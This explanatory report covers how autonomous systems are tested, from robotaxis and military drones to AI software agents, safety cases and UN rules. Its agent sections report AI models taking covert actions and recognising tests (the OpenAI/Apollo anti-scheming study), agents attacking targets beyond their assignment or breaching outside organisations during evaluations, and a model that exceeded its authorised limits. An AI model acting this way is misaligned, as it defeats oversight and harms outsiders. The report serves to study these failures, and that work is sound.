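Now a power cut turns off the traffic lights. The taxis know how to cross a junction without lights, but as a precaution each one asks a remote worker to confirm that the way is clear. Each taxi reaches a dark junction after every six minutes of driving, so if all 500 kept moving, they would send 83 requests a minute. The workers can still answer only ten, so a queue builds up until each taxi gets an answer about once every 50 minutes. It spends six of those minutes driving and the other 44 waiting at a junction. At any moment, about 440 of the 500 taxis are stationary and blocking junctions for everyone else.

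If the company tests one taxi at one dark junction, a worker answers its request within a minute and the taxi passes the test. A trial with ten taxis would go just as well. To find the problem, the company has to simulate the whole fleet and its remote staff, or hold a drill in which hundreds of requests arrive at once. It can also cut the mobile network for every simulated taxi and count how many stop where they block traffic. One solution would be to let the taxis cross without asking, but that would remove a check that sometimes prevents a mistake.

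Cars that share software can also make the same mistake, as probably happened when the seven Waymo cars entered closed lanes on the same day. Companies can limit this danger by installing a new version on a few cars first, but that doesn't help with a fault that every earlier version had.

Taxis can also get in one another's way. Two cars may never meet face to face in a narrow street during a trial of five, but in a fleet of 500 it could happen every day. If both follow the same rule to yield, each may wait for the other to go first.

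### How the street changes after testing

A test result reflects the street as it was when the engineers gathered their data. After the crash in Tempe, the city replaced the brick pattern with rocks that are hard to walk on, and added more signs. Those changes should reduce the number of people who cross there, while a new tram stop or a closed footbridge would increase it.

People also change their behaviour once they know how the taxis drive. Suppose that during the trials one pedestrian in 10,000 stepped out less than 12 metres in front of a taxi. After a year people have learned that the taxis always brake, and one in 2,000 does it. The taxis now face their hardest case five times as often, although nobody has changed the software or the road. Any crash rate the company calculated from the old frequencies is out of date.

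In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) argue that evidence fixed at the design stage can quickly become obsolete. They want the system to keep checking during operation whether conditions still match those its safety argument assumes.

### How a car can tell that it has left its design limits

Engineers call this runtime monitoring. The simplest monitor compares sensor readings with the limits of the operational design domain (ODD). If the company has approved its taxis only for visibility above 250 metres, the monitor raises an alarm when visibility falls to 240.

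Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance use a self-parking car as their example. They start from a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, and trace it back to conditions that can cause it, including fog, rain, poor light and high speed. They give each condition measurable ranges. Fog, for example, has five levels, with visibility below 60 metres at the worst. A network of linked probabilities then combines the current conditions with what the engineers know about the quality of the training data and the tests. It produces a running estimate of how likely the car is to detect objects correctly, and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is.

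The ranges can also be learned from simulated drives, but engineers need to check the results. Two of the rules printed in the paper contradict each other. Under the same conditions of light, fog and sun, one rule puts every speed above about 44 km/h outside the limits, while another accepts speeds above about 57 km/h if the rain is not too heavy.

A monitor can check only the conditions on its list, which in this example contains fog, rain and snow but not smoke. A visibility sensor might register smoke as thick fog and raise the alarm anyway, but only by luck. A monitor of this kind would also have raised no alarm about the woman in Tempe, because the night was dry, the street lights were on and Uber had approved the route for driving after dark. The conditions were inside the ODD, but the software couldn't handle her behaviour.

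False alarms limit how sensitive a monitor can be. Suppose the 500 taxis together drive 150,000 kilometres a day, leave their ODD once every 10,000 kilometres, and have a monitor that raises a false alarm once every 1,000. Even if the monitor catches every real case, the fleet makes 15 necessary stops a day and 150 unnecessary ones. The engineers can make the monitor less sensitive, but then it will miss some real cases. Uber delayed emergency braking by one second because of the same concern about false alarms.

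Unnecessary stops can hurt people too. Waymo's and Zoox's cars injured dozens of test drivers in 2025, according to a TechCrunch investigation that Engadget summarises. The injuries included sprains and whiplash. The most common cause was sudden braking, often for debris that wasn't there.

### When stopping is the dangerous choice

Once a monitor raises an alarm, the car has to do something safe. The usual answer is the minimal risk manoeuvre, which ends with the car at a standstill. But Koopman points out that the industry's definition of the resulting "minimal risk condition" requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. The risk doesn't have to be the lowest available. Which action is safer depends on where the car is and what has just happened:

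| Situation | If the taxi stays where it is | If the taxi moves |
|---|---|---|
| Someone is trapped underneath | Rescuers can reach them | It drags them |
| It is on a tram line | A tram may hit it | It clears the track |
| Deep water covers a fast road ahead | A car behind may run into it | It may lose control in the water |
| It has entered a fire scene | It may block the fire engines | It may drive into people or equipment |

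The company has to test the fallback as thoroughly as ordinary driving, starting from many positions and with some sensors already blocked or damaged. Remote workers can help with the choice, but they need time to understand the scene, and the event that caused the problem may also cut their connection.

Driverless cars that stop or become confused have already caused trouble for emergency crews. In July 2026, America's top vehicle-safety official described a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other first responders (Reuters, *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke*, 2026). In the opinion article *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, Tsipursky (2026) proposes that safety tests cover what a car does when its confidence drops and whether police officers and others with authority can override it. He also wants regulators to define which commands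 remote workers may give a car. These limits should be tested too, because a tired worker who can order a car through a red light is another source of risk.

### Learning from cars in service

In-service monitoring means collecting and reporting safety data after a system has been deployed. The UN's assessment method includes it alongside simulation, track tests, road tests and an audit of the manufacturer. Op den Camp and de Gelder explain that it should give an early warning when a car responds differently than expected, including after a software update. The European project CERTAIN is due to develop a practical method for this by 2028.

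Waymo's construction-zone filing shows how the process works at one company. On 11 April 2026, a car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and entered a planned construction zone. Five similar events followed on 19 April. A safety committee began reviewing them the next day and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars recognised and responded to closures. The seven cars in the Bay Area entered closed lanes a month later. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, decided on a recall on 8 June, and began installing new software on 16 June. It began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

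Through its monitoring, Waymo noticed the events and acted before it reported any injuries from them, but the April measures did not prevent the failures in May. In Phoenix the cars had missed signs at a ramp, while in the Bay Area they drove between cones from the next lane. The first repair probably dealt with too narrow a version of the problem, though the filing doesn't include this explanation.

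To avoid this, engineers have to turn each incident into a family of tests. They reconstruct the event as a concrete scenario, replace its values with ranges, and run the new software across those ranges. Volvo's 20 variations of the Tempe crash are a small example. Cruise, by contrast, reported that its updated software would have kept the car stationary in the October crash. That result is necessary, but it covers only one set of values. The company would also need to vary the person's position, the angle of the impact and which sensors were blocked. It should keep the old tests too, because a car that now remains stationary after every collision might block a tram line.

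Until the new software is ready, the company can narrow the ODD. On the day of the flood incident in San Antonio, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that might flood. It was still developing the permanent repair when it filed the recall in May. Such a restriction depends on good forecasts and maps. If a blocked drain unexpectedly floods a road, a car with the old software may still drive into the water.

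Monitoring also depends on the company telling others what it finds. Cruise (2024) published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel into what Cruise had told the authorities after the October crash. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators and city officials the next day. Cruise's representatives played or tried to play the full video in those meetings, but connection problems probably disrupted the video in three of them, and nobody from Cruise pointed out the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permit three weeks later.

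Even an honest company can miss events in its own records. Zoox searched for similar cases after the fire in Las Vegas and reported that this was the only one. But a search based on what the software recognised at the time will miss smoke that the software failed to detect. The taxi company would need people to watch samples of the raw video. It would also need a simple way for firefighters, tram drivers and pedestrians to report a taxi that behaved strangely, because they may notice failures that the taxi's logs don't show.

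## Can military systems and software agents be tested in the same way?

Engineers test driverless taxis, armed drones and software agents with many of the same methods, but a good result proves less about a drone or an agent than about a taxi. Most people near a taxi want it to detect them and try to keep out of its way, while an enemy facing a drone wants it to fail and looks for conditions its engineers never tested. Software agents usually have fewer enemies, but nobody can list in advance everything their users will ask them to do.

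### How the American military tests autonomy

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises government engineers on testing systems such as an uncrewed underwater vehicle that searches a harbour for mines. It covers testing during development, when the engineers want to know whether the design meets its requirements. A separate Department of Defense manual (2024) covers operational testing, which comes later and has sailors or soldiers use the system in realistic conditions.

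The guidebook recommends involving testers from the time the requirements are written, because requirements for autonomous behaviour are often vague, inconsistent or untestable. For example, "search the harbour thoroughly" can't be tested until it is replaced with something measurable, such as "detect 95 per cent of mines in water up to 30 metres deep", along with a list of the kinds of mine.

To test a system, engineers divide its mission into tasks, such as following a route, recognising a mine and returning to the ship. They test each task, fix what fails, test again and gradually combine the tasks. In the older approach, the manufacturer's tests, the government's development tests and the operational tests followed one another as separate stages. The guidebook calls for these stages to overlap and for testing to continue after the military has accepted the system.

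The engineers also combine three kinds of test. In a live test, real people operate real equipment. In a virtual test, real people operate simulated equipment, and in a constructive test the people are simulated too. For example, a real vehicle could move through an empty bay while a computer feeds it sonar echoes from simulated mines and a sailor supervises it along with twenty simulated vehicles. As with Feng and colleagues' track tests with virtual traffic, engineers may learn little about the sensors this way.

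Finally, the engineers have to combine the results from parts, simulations and live trials into a judgement about the whole mission. If a mission has five tasks that don't affect one another, a vehicle that completes each one 98 per cent of the time will complete all five about 90 per cent of the time. But tasks often do affect one another. A vehicle that drifts five metres off its route may still pass its navigation test, but the drift could make its sonar miss a mine. Only a test of the complete mission would reveal this.

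The guidebook also warns that components whose workings nobody can inspect may perform unpredictably in untested scenarios. *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, from the Department of Defense's test office, says that comprehensive testing has become difficult for many AI components.

### What American weapons policy requires

Stricter rules apply if the vehicle carries a weapon. Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Tests must give sufficient confidence that it will work as expected against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The weapon must also complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or request an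 operator's input. This resembles an operational design domain (ODD) with a minimal risk manoeuvre when the system reaches its limits.

Three senior officials must approve most such weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the military uses them. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised systems that protect ships and bases by shooting down incoming missiles. An approved weapon needs new approval if there is a substantial change to its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets, or to the countermeasures it is likely to meet. After operational testing, engineers must check that each software change has left critical safety features intact. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior reviews for urgent military need, but the directive's separate testing section would still apply.

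The directive doesn't say how much confidence is sufficient. Paul Scharre (2023) of the American research institute CNAS pointed out that the new wording is softer than the previous version's, which required these measures to "ensure" that weapons worked as intended. No amount of testing could have literally met that requirement, but a programme manager can now argue about what is sufficient. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the whole directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of these weapons.

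Weapons testers also have to measure two opposite failures, firing at something harmless and failing to fire at a threat. In an uncertain situation a taxi can usually stop, but a ship's defences that hold fire may let a missile through. The directive therefore says that minimising failures does not mean never engaging a target. Suppose the ship tracks 1,000 approaching objects, of which 10 are missiles. If its software recognises every missile but mistakes 1 per cent of the harmless objects for missiles, it will flag about 20 objects, and about half of them will be harmless. Engineers can set the software to flag fewer objects, but it may then miss a missile. The commander has to decide which error is worse before a tester can set a pass mark.

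American policy is also changing. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the department in June to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, so the 2023 requirements may not last. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, says that revised targeting doctrine, approved in April, foresees AI initiating actions while people monitor it. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always involved in critical decisions. If people move from starting attacks to monitoring them, a role like that of Uber's safety driver in Tempe, testers will have to find out whether they can intervene in time.

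Some software that influences attacks gets less attention. The guidebook leaves out decision aids that do not physically act, and the directive leaves out cyberspace capabilities. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system itself. A drone may accurately hit the building it was sent to strike and still kill the wrong people if that software chose the wrong building.

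### An opponent who looks for the untested case

Suppose the mine-hunting vehicle cannot recognise a mine wrapped in fishing net. If stray nets cover one mine in 10,000, this weakness hardly affects the vehicle's detection rate, and engineers might reasonably put off fixing it. But an enemy who discovers the weakness will wrap every mine, and the vehicle's miss rate will rise from 0.01 per cent towards 100 per cent, even though the vehicle and the harbour have not changed.

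Importance sampling and the zero-failure formula both rely on how often situations occur in ordinary use. An enemy undermines both methods by seeking out situations that make the system fail, so those situations occur more often. Testers therefore have to rank weaknesses by how easily an enemy could exploit them as well as by how often they arise in ordinary use.

The guidebook recommends looking for those weaknesses through adversarial testing, in which a team plays the enemy. But the real enemy has an advantage, because it needs only one weakness that the team missed. If the vehicle has 20 exploitable weaknesses and the team has an 80 per cent chance of finding each one, the team has about a 1 per cent chance of finding them all, and on average it will miss four. The enemy may also have years to look, and might capture a vehicle to experiment on.

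The military therefore has to repair weapons quickly once an enemy finds a weakness. The directive requires tests to show that the system's algorithms can be rapidly reprogrammed with new data. But each repair creates a new version, and the engineers can't assume that all the evidence from earlier tests still applies. They may have to choose between a vehicle with a weakness the enemy already knows and one with a barely tested repair.

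CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) calls for rigorous test methods and cites reports that basic autonomy already guides drones in Ukraine. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, two officials wrote in an October 2026 letter that the Pentagon will decide which autonomous systems to buy in quantity based on evidence from competitions, exercises and combat.

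Combat tests a weapon against an opponent who is really trying to defeat it, which no exercise fully reproduces. But combat records can hide mistakes. If a drone destroys a farmer's lorry that it took for a military one, its operators may record a success unless someone inspects the site. Testing in combat also endangers nearby civilians, and a weapon that has performed well may do worse once the enemy changes tactics.

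### Software agents have no natural boundary

The software agents in this section use a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, to decide which tools to use and how. The tools might include a web browser, an email account or a company database. The taxi company might give such an agent to its customer service department. After a power failure strands hundreds of taxis, a manager types: "Refund everyone whose trip was cut short yesterday."

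The agent reads 3,000 trip records, decides who qualifies and sends the payments. If each decision has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious mistake, independent of the others, the chance of at least one is about 26 per cent. But the mistakes may not be independent. If the agent takes "cut short" to include trips where passengers changed their minds and got out early, it may repeat the error hundreds of times before anyone checks.

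A taxi always has the same basic job, so the company can describe its ODD in terms of roads, speeds and weather. The agent has no comparable natural limits. The manager might ask it to issue refunds in the morning and change the payroll program in the afternoon. Its tools can also change, for instance when the supplier of the booking database renames a column. The agent can have opponents as well, since someone might email it to try to trick it into paying them.

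Testers can still write scenarios for the agent, with ranges for variables such as the number of trips, missing records and ambiguous requests. But they can't measure what share of all possible requests these scenarios cover, because they have no complete list of requests.

### Why one success is not enough

Agents often produce different results on repeated runs of the same task, partly because language models usually generate text with some randomness. A test that runs each task once therefore measures how often an agent succeeds across tasks, but not how consistently it succeeds at the same task. If an agent succeeds at a task 90 per cent of the time and its attempts are independent, it has only a 43 per cent chance of succeeding eight times in a row (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43).

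| Success rate on each try | At least one success in eight tries | Eight successes in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 90% | More than 99.99% | 43% |
| 99% | More than 99.99% | 92% |
| 99.9% | More than 99.99% | 99% |

A mathematician looking for one correct proof might care about the middle column, because she can discard the failures, but the taxi company cares about the last column, because it can't easily take back a payment.

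The 43 per cent applies if every task is equally hard. Suppose instead that the agent always succeeds on 80 per cent of the tasks and succeeds half the time on the rest. Its average success rate is still 90 per cent, but it completes about 80 per cent of the tasks eight times in a row. The agent would be very reliable for a company that does only the easy tasks, but would fail half the time for one that does only the hard tasks.

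Real results show the same unevenness. In *τ-bench*, published in 2024, Yao, Shinn and colleagues tested agents with simulated customers of a shop and an airline. OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 61 per cent of the shop's tasks on a single try. If all the tasks had been equally hard, it would have completed about 2 per cent of them eight times in a row. It actually completed just under 25 per cent, so it was dependable on some tasks and erratic on many others. Later models do much better on a single try, but a company still needs to repeat the tests to know which of its tasks an agent can do dependably.

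Repeated runs also reveal bad behaviour that a single run would probably miss. In September 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported on tests of a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. In a complete simulation, the model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs, according to The Next Web. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so in 6.3 per cent. The institute tested Astra without some of the public version's safeguards, so the figure doesn't apply to that version.

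If the behaviour occurs in 29.2 per cent of runs, testers need nine runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. At 6.3 per cent, they need 47. If it occurred once in 10,000 runs, they would need about 30,000, and a popular agent could still produce it every day.

### Benchmarks that stop measuring

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to compare systems. METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, gives agents software tasks and records how long each one takes a skilled person. It then fits a curve to the results to find the task length at which the agent succeeds in half of its attempts, which it calls the agent's 50 per cent time horizon. An agent with a four-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person four hours, however long the agent itself takes.

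A system that fails half the time is too unreliable for most jobs. In METR's first study of these horizons, from 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour at a 50 per cent success rate, but only about 15 minutes at 80 per cent. A company that needed 99 per cent would have to look at much shorter tasks still, and rare faults in the benchmark's scoring would then heavily affect the result.

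By May 2026 the strongest agents had reached the limit of what METR could reliably measure. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and states that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To estimate a 50 per cent horizon, METR needs tasks long enough for the agent to fail about half of them, and it has few that long. The estimates also depend on the choice of curve. In March, METR corrected its modelling, which reduced the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent.

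The tasks can also be flawed. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems, and an agent passes each one if its fix satisfies automatic tests. According to The Decoder, OpenAI reported in February 2026 on an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4 per cent of them, or about 82, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. An agent that solved all 500 problems could therefore have scored only about 84 per cent.

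OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which can raise their scores. The two errors may not cancel out, because faulty tests penalise good solutions while memorised answers reward models that may be unable to solve new problems. The 59.4 per cent figure doesn't apply to the other 362 problems, because OpenAI deliberately chose problems that had caused trouble. OpenAI sells models that this benchmark ranks, so its verdict needs an outside check. The research organisation Epoch AI reached a similar verdict in September 2026, when it rated the benchmark "flawed".

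### Agents that recognise a test

A driverless taxi brakes for a dummy as it would for a person if its sensors can't tell them apart. A software agent may detect signs of a test, such as a customer named "Test User" or a database with only ten tidy records, and behave differently. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is being tested.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British organisation that studies deception by AI models, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They had trained models to avoid covert actions, such as deliberately withholding relevant information from the user. After this training, the share of test runs in which OpenAI's o3 took covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

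However, the models often wrote in their reasoning that the situation looked like a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers altered that reasoning to make the models more aware of being tested, and more common when they made the models less aware. The training may have made the models more honest, but at least part of the improvement may have come from better recognition of tests. The researchers could study only the awareness that the models wrote down, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

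An agent that can recognise tests may misbehave much more often in use than in testing. Suppose, to use invented figures, that it misbehaves in 0.1 per cent of cases when it thinks it is being tested and in 5 per cent when it doesn't. Suppose also that it recognises 90 per cent of tests and mistakes 5 per cent of real work for a test. Testers will measure a rate of about 0.6 per cent, while customers will experience about 4.8 per cent, eight times as much. Running more tests would make the 0.6 per cent estimate more precise but no closer to 4.8 per cent.

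Testers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real work, including its spelling mistakes and half-finished files. They can also compare test results with the logs of agents already in use. If misbehaviour is much more common in the logs, the tests were misleading.

### When the test reaches outsiders

A fenced track separates a test car from the public, but several tests of software agents in 2026 did not reliably separate the agents from outside systems. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR investigated and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency.

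None of these organisations had agreed to take part in a test. The companies had a good reason to test, since they wanted to find dangerous abilities before customers could use them, but they exposed outsiders to that same danger. Before running such a test, a company needs evidence that its test environment is properly sealed off, and it needs someone watching who can stop every agent at once. Testing one agent would not be enough, because a large group may do things that no single agent would, just as 500 taxis can block a city that ten would not.

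After further incidents, OpenAI paused much of its work with its most capable models, including evaluations that involved tools. The Associated Press reported in September that the company would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Stopping tests protects outsiders for a while, but it also delays what the company could learn from the tests.

Tests also stopped a release. On 28 September, Reuters reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. Tests before deployment are meant to catch such problems. But outsiders can't tell from "not reliably" how often the model exceeded those limits, or what failure rate OpenAI would have accepted. OpenAI also made the decision itself,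 and another company with similar results might have released its model.

### What carries over

The taxi company can give its refund agent an artificial ODD by restricting its permissions. It might let the agent read trip records and pay at most £50 per passenger and £5,000 a day. If the payment system enforces those limits, they hold even when the agent misunderstands its instructions, and the company can check them separately, for example by attempting a £51 payment.

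The restriction makes the agent less useful, just as refusing to drive in heavy rain makes a taxi less useful. If the average refund is £10, repaying 3,000 passengers will take six days. The limits also cover only the actions somebody thought to restrict. An agent that can't overpay may still be able to email every passenger and promise free travel for a year.

Staged release also works. Staff could approve an agent's first 20 refunds one by one, then let it make more while they check a random sample. If 300 sampled refunds contain no error, the company can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate for that job is below 1 per cent. Armed forces can expand the use of a weapon in the same way, starting in a small area with few civilians. But an enemy may save its best countermeasure until the weapon is in wide use.

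Monitoring has to be faster for agents than for taxis. An agent can send a thousand payments before a person has read the first alert, so the company needs an automatic stop, for instance when refunds exceed twice the usual rate. The company has to test that stop as carefully as a taxi's minimal risk manoeuvre. If the agent marks each passenger as refunded before it sends the money, stopping the agent at the wrong moment will leave some passengers marked as refunded but unpaid.

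The taxi company cannot so easily apply the methods behind its crash statistics to a software agent. A mile is about the same for every taxi, but one agent task may take three actions and another three thousand. Police record human crashes, but few offices record how often their staff refund the wrong person, so the company may have to measure its own staff to get a human benchmark. If the company next asks the agent to change the payroll program, the 300 correct refunds will be almost no help in predicting the result.

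## How is the evidence put together, and who checks it?

The taxi company now has simulation results, track tests, driving records, a proof about following distances and a long list of situations. An approval authority can't judge these one at a time, because it needs to know what each result is meant to show. The company therefore writes a safety case, a structured argument that links each piece of evidence to a claim about the taxi.

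### A safety case for one bus stop

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety-case templates for Dstl that use claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement about the system, evidence is the factual material behind the claim, and an argument explains why the evidence supports it. A claim that the company doesn't justify is an assumption. A claim such as "the system is adequately safe" is too vague to test, so engineers divide it into smaller claims until evidence can directly support or refute each one.

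A full case for the taxi might run to hundreds of pages, but an invented one about passing stopped buses has the same parts:

| Part | What the company writes |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The taxi is acceptably safe when it passes stopped buses in the new city |
| Sub-claim A | The company knows the dangerous situations at the city's bus stops |
| Evidence for A | 10,000 recorded passes, and lists from bus drivers and wheelchair users |
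| Sub-claim B | At 30 km/h, the taxi stops in time for any pedestrian who comes into view at least 15 metres ahead |
| Evidence for B | 50,000 simulated passes, and 40 track tests on wet asphalt |
| Assumption behind B | The road always allows braking of at least 4 m/s² |
| Sub-claim C | In rain too heavy for its sensors, the taxi notices and pulls over safely |
| Evidence for C | Tests with sprayed water and blocked cameras |

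The argument is that the taxi is acceptably safe if the company knows the dangers, the taxi copes with them, and it stops driving when conditions exceed its limits. The authority has to check this reasoning as well as the evidence. It would find a gap here, because sub-claim B leaves out pedestrians who come into view less than 15 metres ahead. The company has to add a claim about them or show that the risk to them is acceptably low.

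### How one wrong assumption spreads

Track tests confirm that the taxi stops in about 13 metres from 30 km/h on a wet road. But at some stops in the new city, taxis passing a bus drive along tram tracks. Suppose the wet steel rails allow braking of only 2.5 m/s². The taxi then needs 18 metres to stop, so sub-claim B is false. The top claim loses its support too, even though the track tests contained no mistakes and the evidence for A and C is sound.

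Other parts of the full case, such as the safe gap behind another vehicle or the distance the taxi needs to pull over, may depend on the same braking figure. If the case records where the company used each assumption, engineers can find all the affected claims. Otherwise they might slow the taxi to 27 km/h beside buses, so that it can just stop within 15 metres on the rails, but overlook the other places where it brakes on rails.

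Small doubts add up even if no assumption has failed. Suppose a case depends on 100 claims that must all be true, and the authority is 99 per cent sure of each. If the doubts are independent, the chance that every claim is true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Engineers can reduce this problem by supporting important claims in more than one way. Bloomfield and colleagues describe this kind of confidence calculation as "very much a research topic". Engineers often judge instead that the remaining doubts no longer matter much.

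### Writing down why the argument might fail

A defeater is a reason why a claim might not hold. Bloomfield and colleagues call it rebutting if it gives a reason to believe the opposite, such as a track test in which the taxi hit the dummy. They call it undercutting if it gives a reason to doubt the claim without showing that it is false. For example, the company did all 40 track tests on plain asphalt, so the results don't show how well the taxi brakes on rails.

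The company answers a defeater by adding evidence, changing the taxi, or changing the claim. It could test the taxi on wet rails, lower its speed beside buses, or keep it away from streets with tram tracks. The company then adds the doubt and its answer to the case.

Engineers can look for defeaters by writing a counter-case, which argues that the taxi is unsafe, or by asking outsiders to look for them. Bloomfield and colleagues held two workshops at which defence officials and outside experts from the United States and Germany looked for weaknesses in their templates.

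### What SACE and UL 4600 require

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, from the University of York (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), sets out how to build a safety case from the first concept of a system to its final tests. It divides the top claim, that the system is safe, into safety inside the system's defined operating conditions and safety outside them. The company therefore has to explain what happens when heavy rain starts during a trip, or when a person takes over the driving. It also has to argue that its list of hazardous scenarios is complete and correct.

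SACE covers only the work done before deployment. It focuses on one system at a time and does not explicitly consider the extra risks of several working together, so a company could follow it carefully and still miss the fleet-wide queue for remote help that a power cut can cause. Hawkins and colleagues also assume that someone has already defined "sufficiently safe", though they acknowledge that defining it can be extremely difficult.

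UL 4600 is an American standard for autonomous products, first published in 2020, and Koopman was its principal author. It requires a safety case that covers the product's whole life, including maintenance and software updates. It lists hazards and common mistakes that the company must consider, and the company has to justify leaving out any that don't apply. It also requires independent assessment and continued measurement after release. But it doesn't set a maximum crash rate or a minimum number of test miles, so a company can follow the standard and still have a weak argument that its product is safe.

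### Evidence that only confirms

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft type had a safety case, which the manufacturer BAE Systems had helped to prepare over the previous few years.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official Nimrod Review (2009), concluded that a careful safety case would have exposed the danger of fuel reaching a hot pipe. He found that the people responsible had treated the case as paperwork because they assumed the aircraft was safe after more than 30 years of flying. According to his review, BAE Systems left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified, and did not make this clear to the defence ministry. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without checking it properly.

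The taxi company could make the same mistake. If its taxis have driven millions of miles in its old city without a death, its engineers may see the new safety case as a formality and look only for evidence that supports it.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, considers this a weakness of the method itself. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe will notice supporting evidence and discount the rest. She wanted engineers to look for ways the system could cause harm, starting early enough to change the design. She also found little evidence, beyond personal experience and opinion, that safety cases make systems safer.

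Listing defeaters explicitly answers part of Leveson's objection, because engineers have to look for failures while they write the case. But engineers who believe their taxi is safe may list only the doubts they can easily answer.

An independent assessor can add the harder ones, but an assessor who is supposed to be independent may not be, as happened with the Nimrod's adviser. Assessors need time, the original data, and enough security to report unwelcome findings. The authority can check their work by asking what they found and what the company changed as a result.

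Measurements after deployment can show that a claim is false, even if its authors believed it. UL 4600 calls these measurements safety performance indicators. The company links each one to a claim and sets a threshold beyond which the claim no longer holds. The taxis can estimate the road's grip whenever they brake hard. One reliable reading of 2.5 metres per second squared would refute the assumption behind sub-claim B, perhaps months before anyone got hurt.

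Most indicators are less conclusive. A European Commission paper for a UN meeting in October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, reports tests of several on data that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The summary gives results for two, and distance to the vehicle ahead was the better one. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, it would pick out the crash about 88 per cent of the time. That could help reveal a trend across a fleet, but the data came from human drivers, and driverless cars may crash in other ways.

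### The UN framework

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted two texts on automated driving systems. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, manufacturers have to do the following:

- Run a safety management system, meaning company-wide procedures for finding and controlling risks, and have it audited.
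- Test the vehicle in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and show that the simulators and other test environments are credible.
- Present a safety case showing that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk.
- Monitor the vehicles in service, report on their performance, and equip them to record safety data.

Neither text contains a numerical pass mark. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, said in March that the rules rely more on management, safety cases and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026). The requirements for the driving itself are stated in words, such as this one from the draft, quoted by Sidley: "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision".

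A fixed number would be hard to apply fairly to both a motorway lorry and a city taxi, and no manufacturer could prove a very low death rate before deployment. But without a fixed number, much depends on the authority's judgement. The authority can demand demonstrations, audits or more tests, and two authorities could reach different conclusions about the same safety case.

The rules still have gaps. In September 2026 British officials listed requirements in the UN Regulation that lack instructions for assessing them, and assessments that don't correspond to any requirement. Japan has raised the problem of end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perceiving the road to deciding how to drive. Investigators may be unable to find out why such a system made a mistake. Its safety case is also harder to divide into parts, because the company can't test pedestrian detection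 separately from braking if one network does both and nobody can see where one ends and the other begins.

The UN plans further work on both texts until 2029. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the international motoring federation (FIA) calls the rules a beginning rather than "the definitive validation" of the technology.

### When the two UN texts take effect

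Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States and China, and it doesn't bind companies directly. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that the forum's vote establishes the regulation, and each member then starts its own process for adopting some or all of it. A country that decides it can't adopt the regulation must tell the forum why. China has said its national rules build on the draft and add more detailed provisions.

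UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement on type approval, under which an authority approves a type of vehicle before the manufacturer sells it. Countries that apply the regulation recognise one another's approvals, so the taxi company would not have to repeat the whole technical assessment in each one, although it might still need local permission to carry passengers. The United States has not joined the 1958 agreement.

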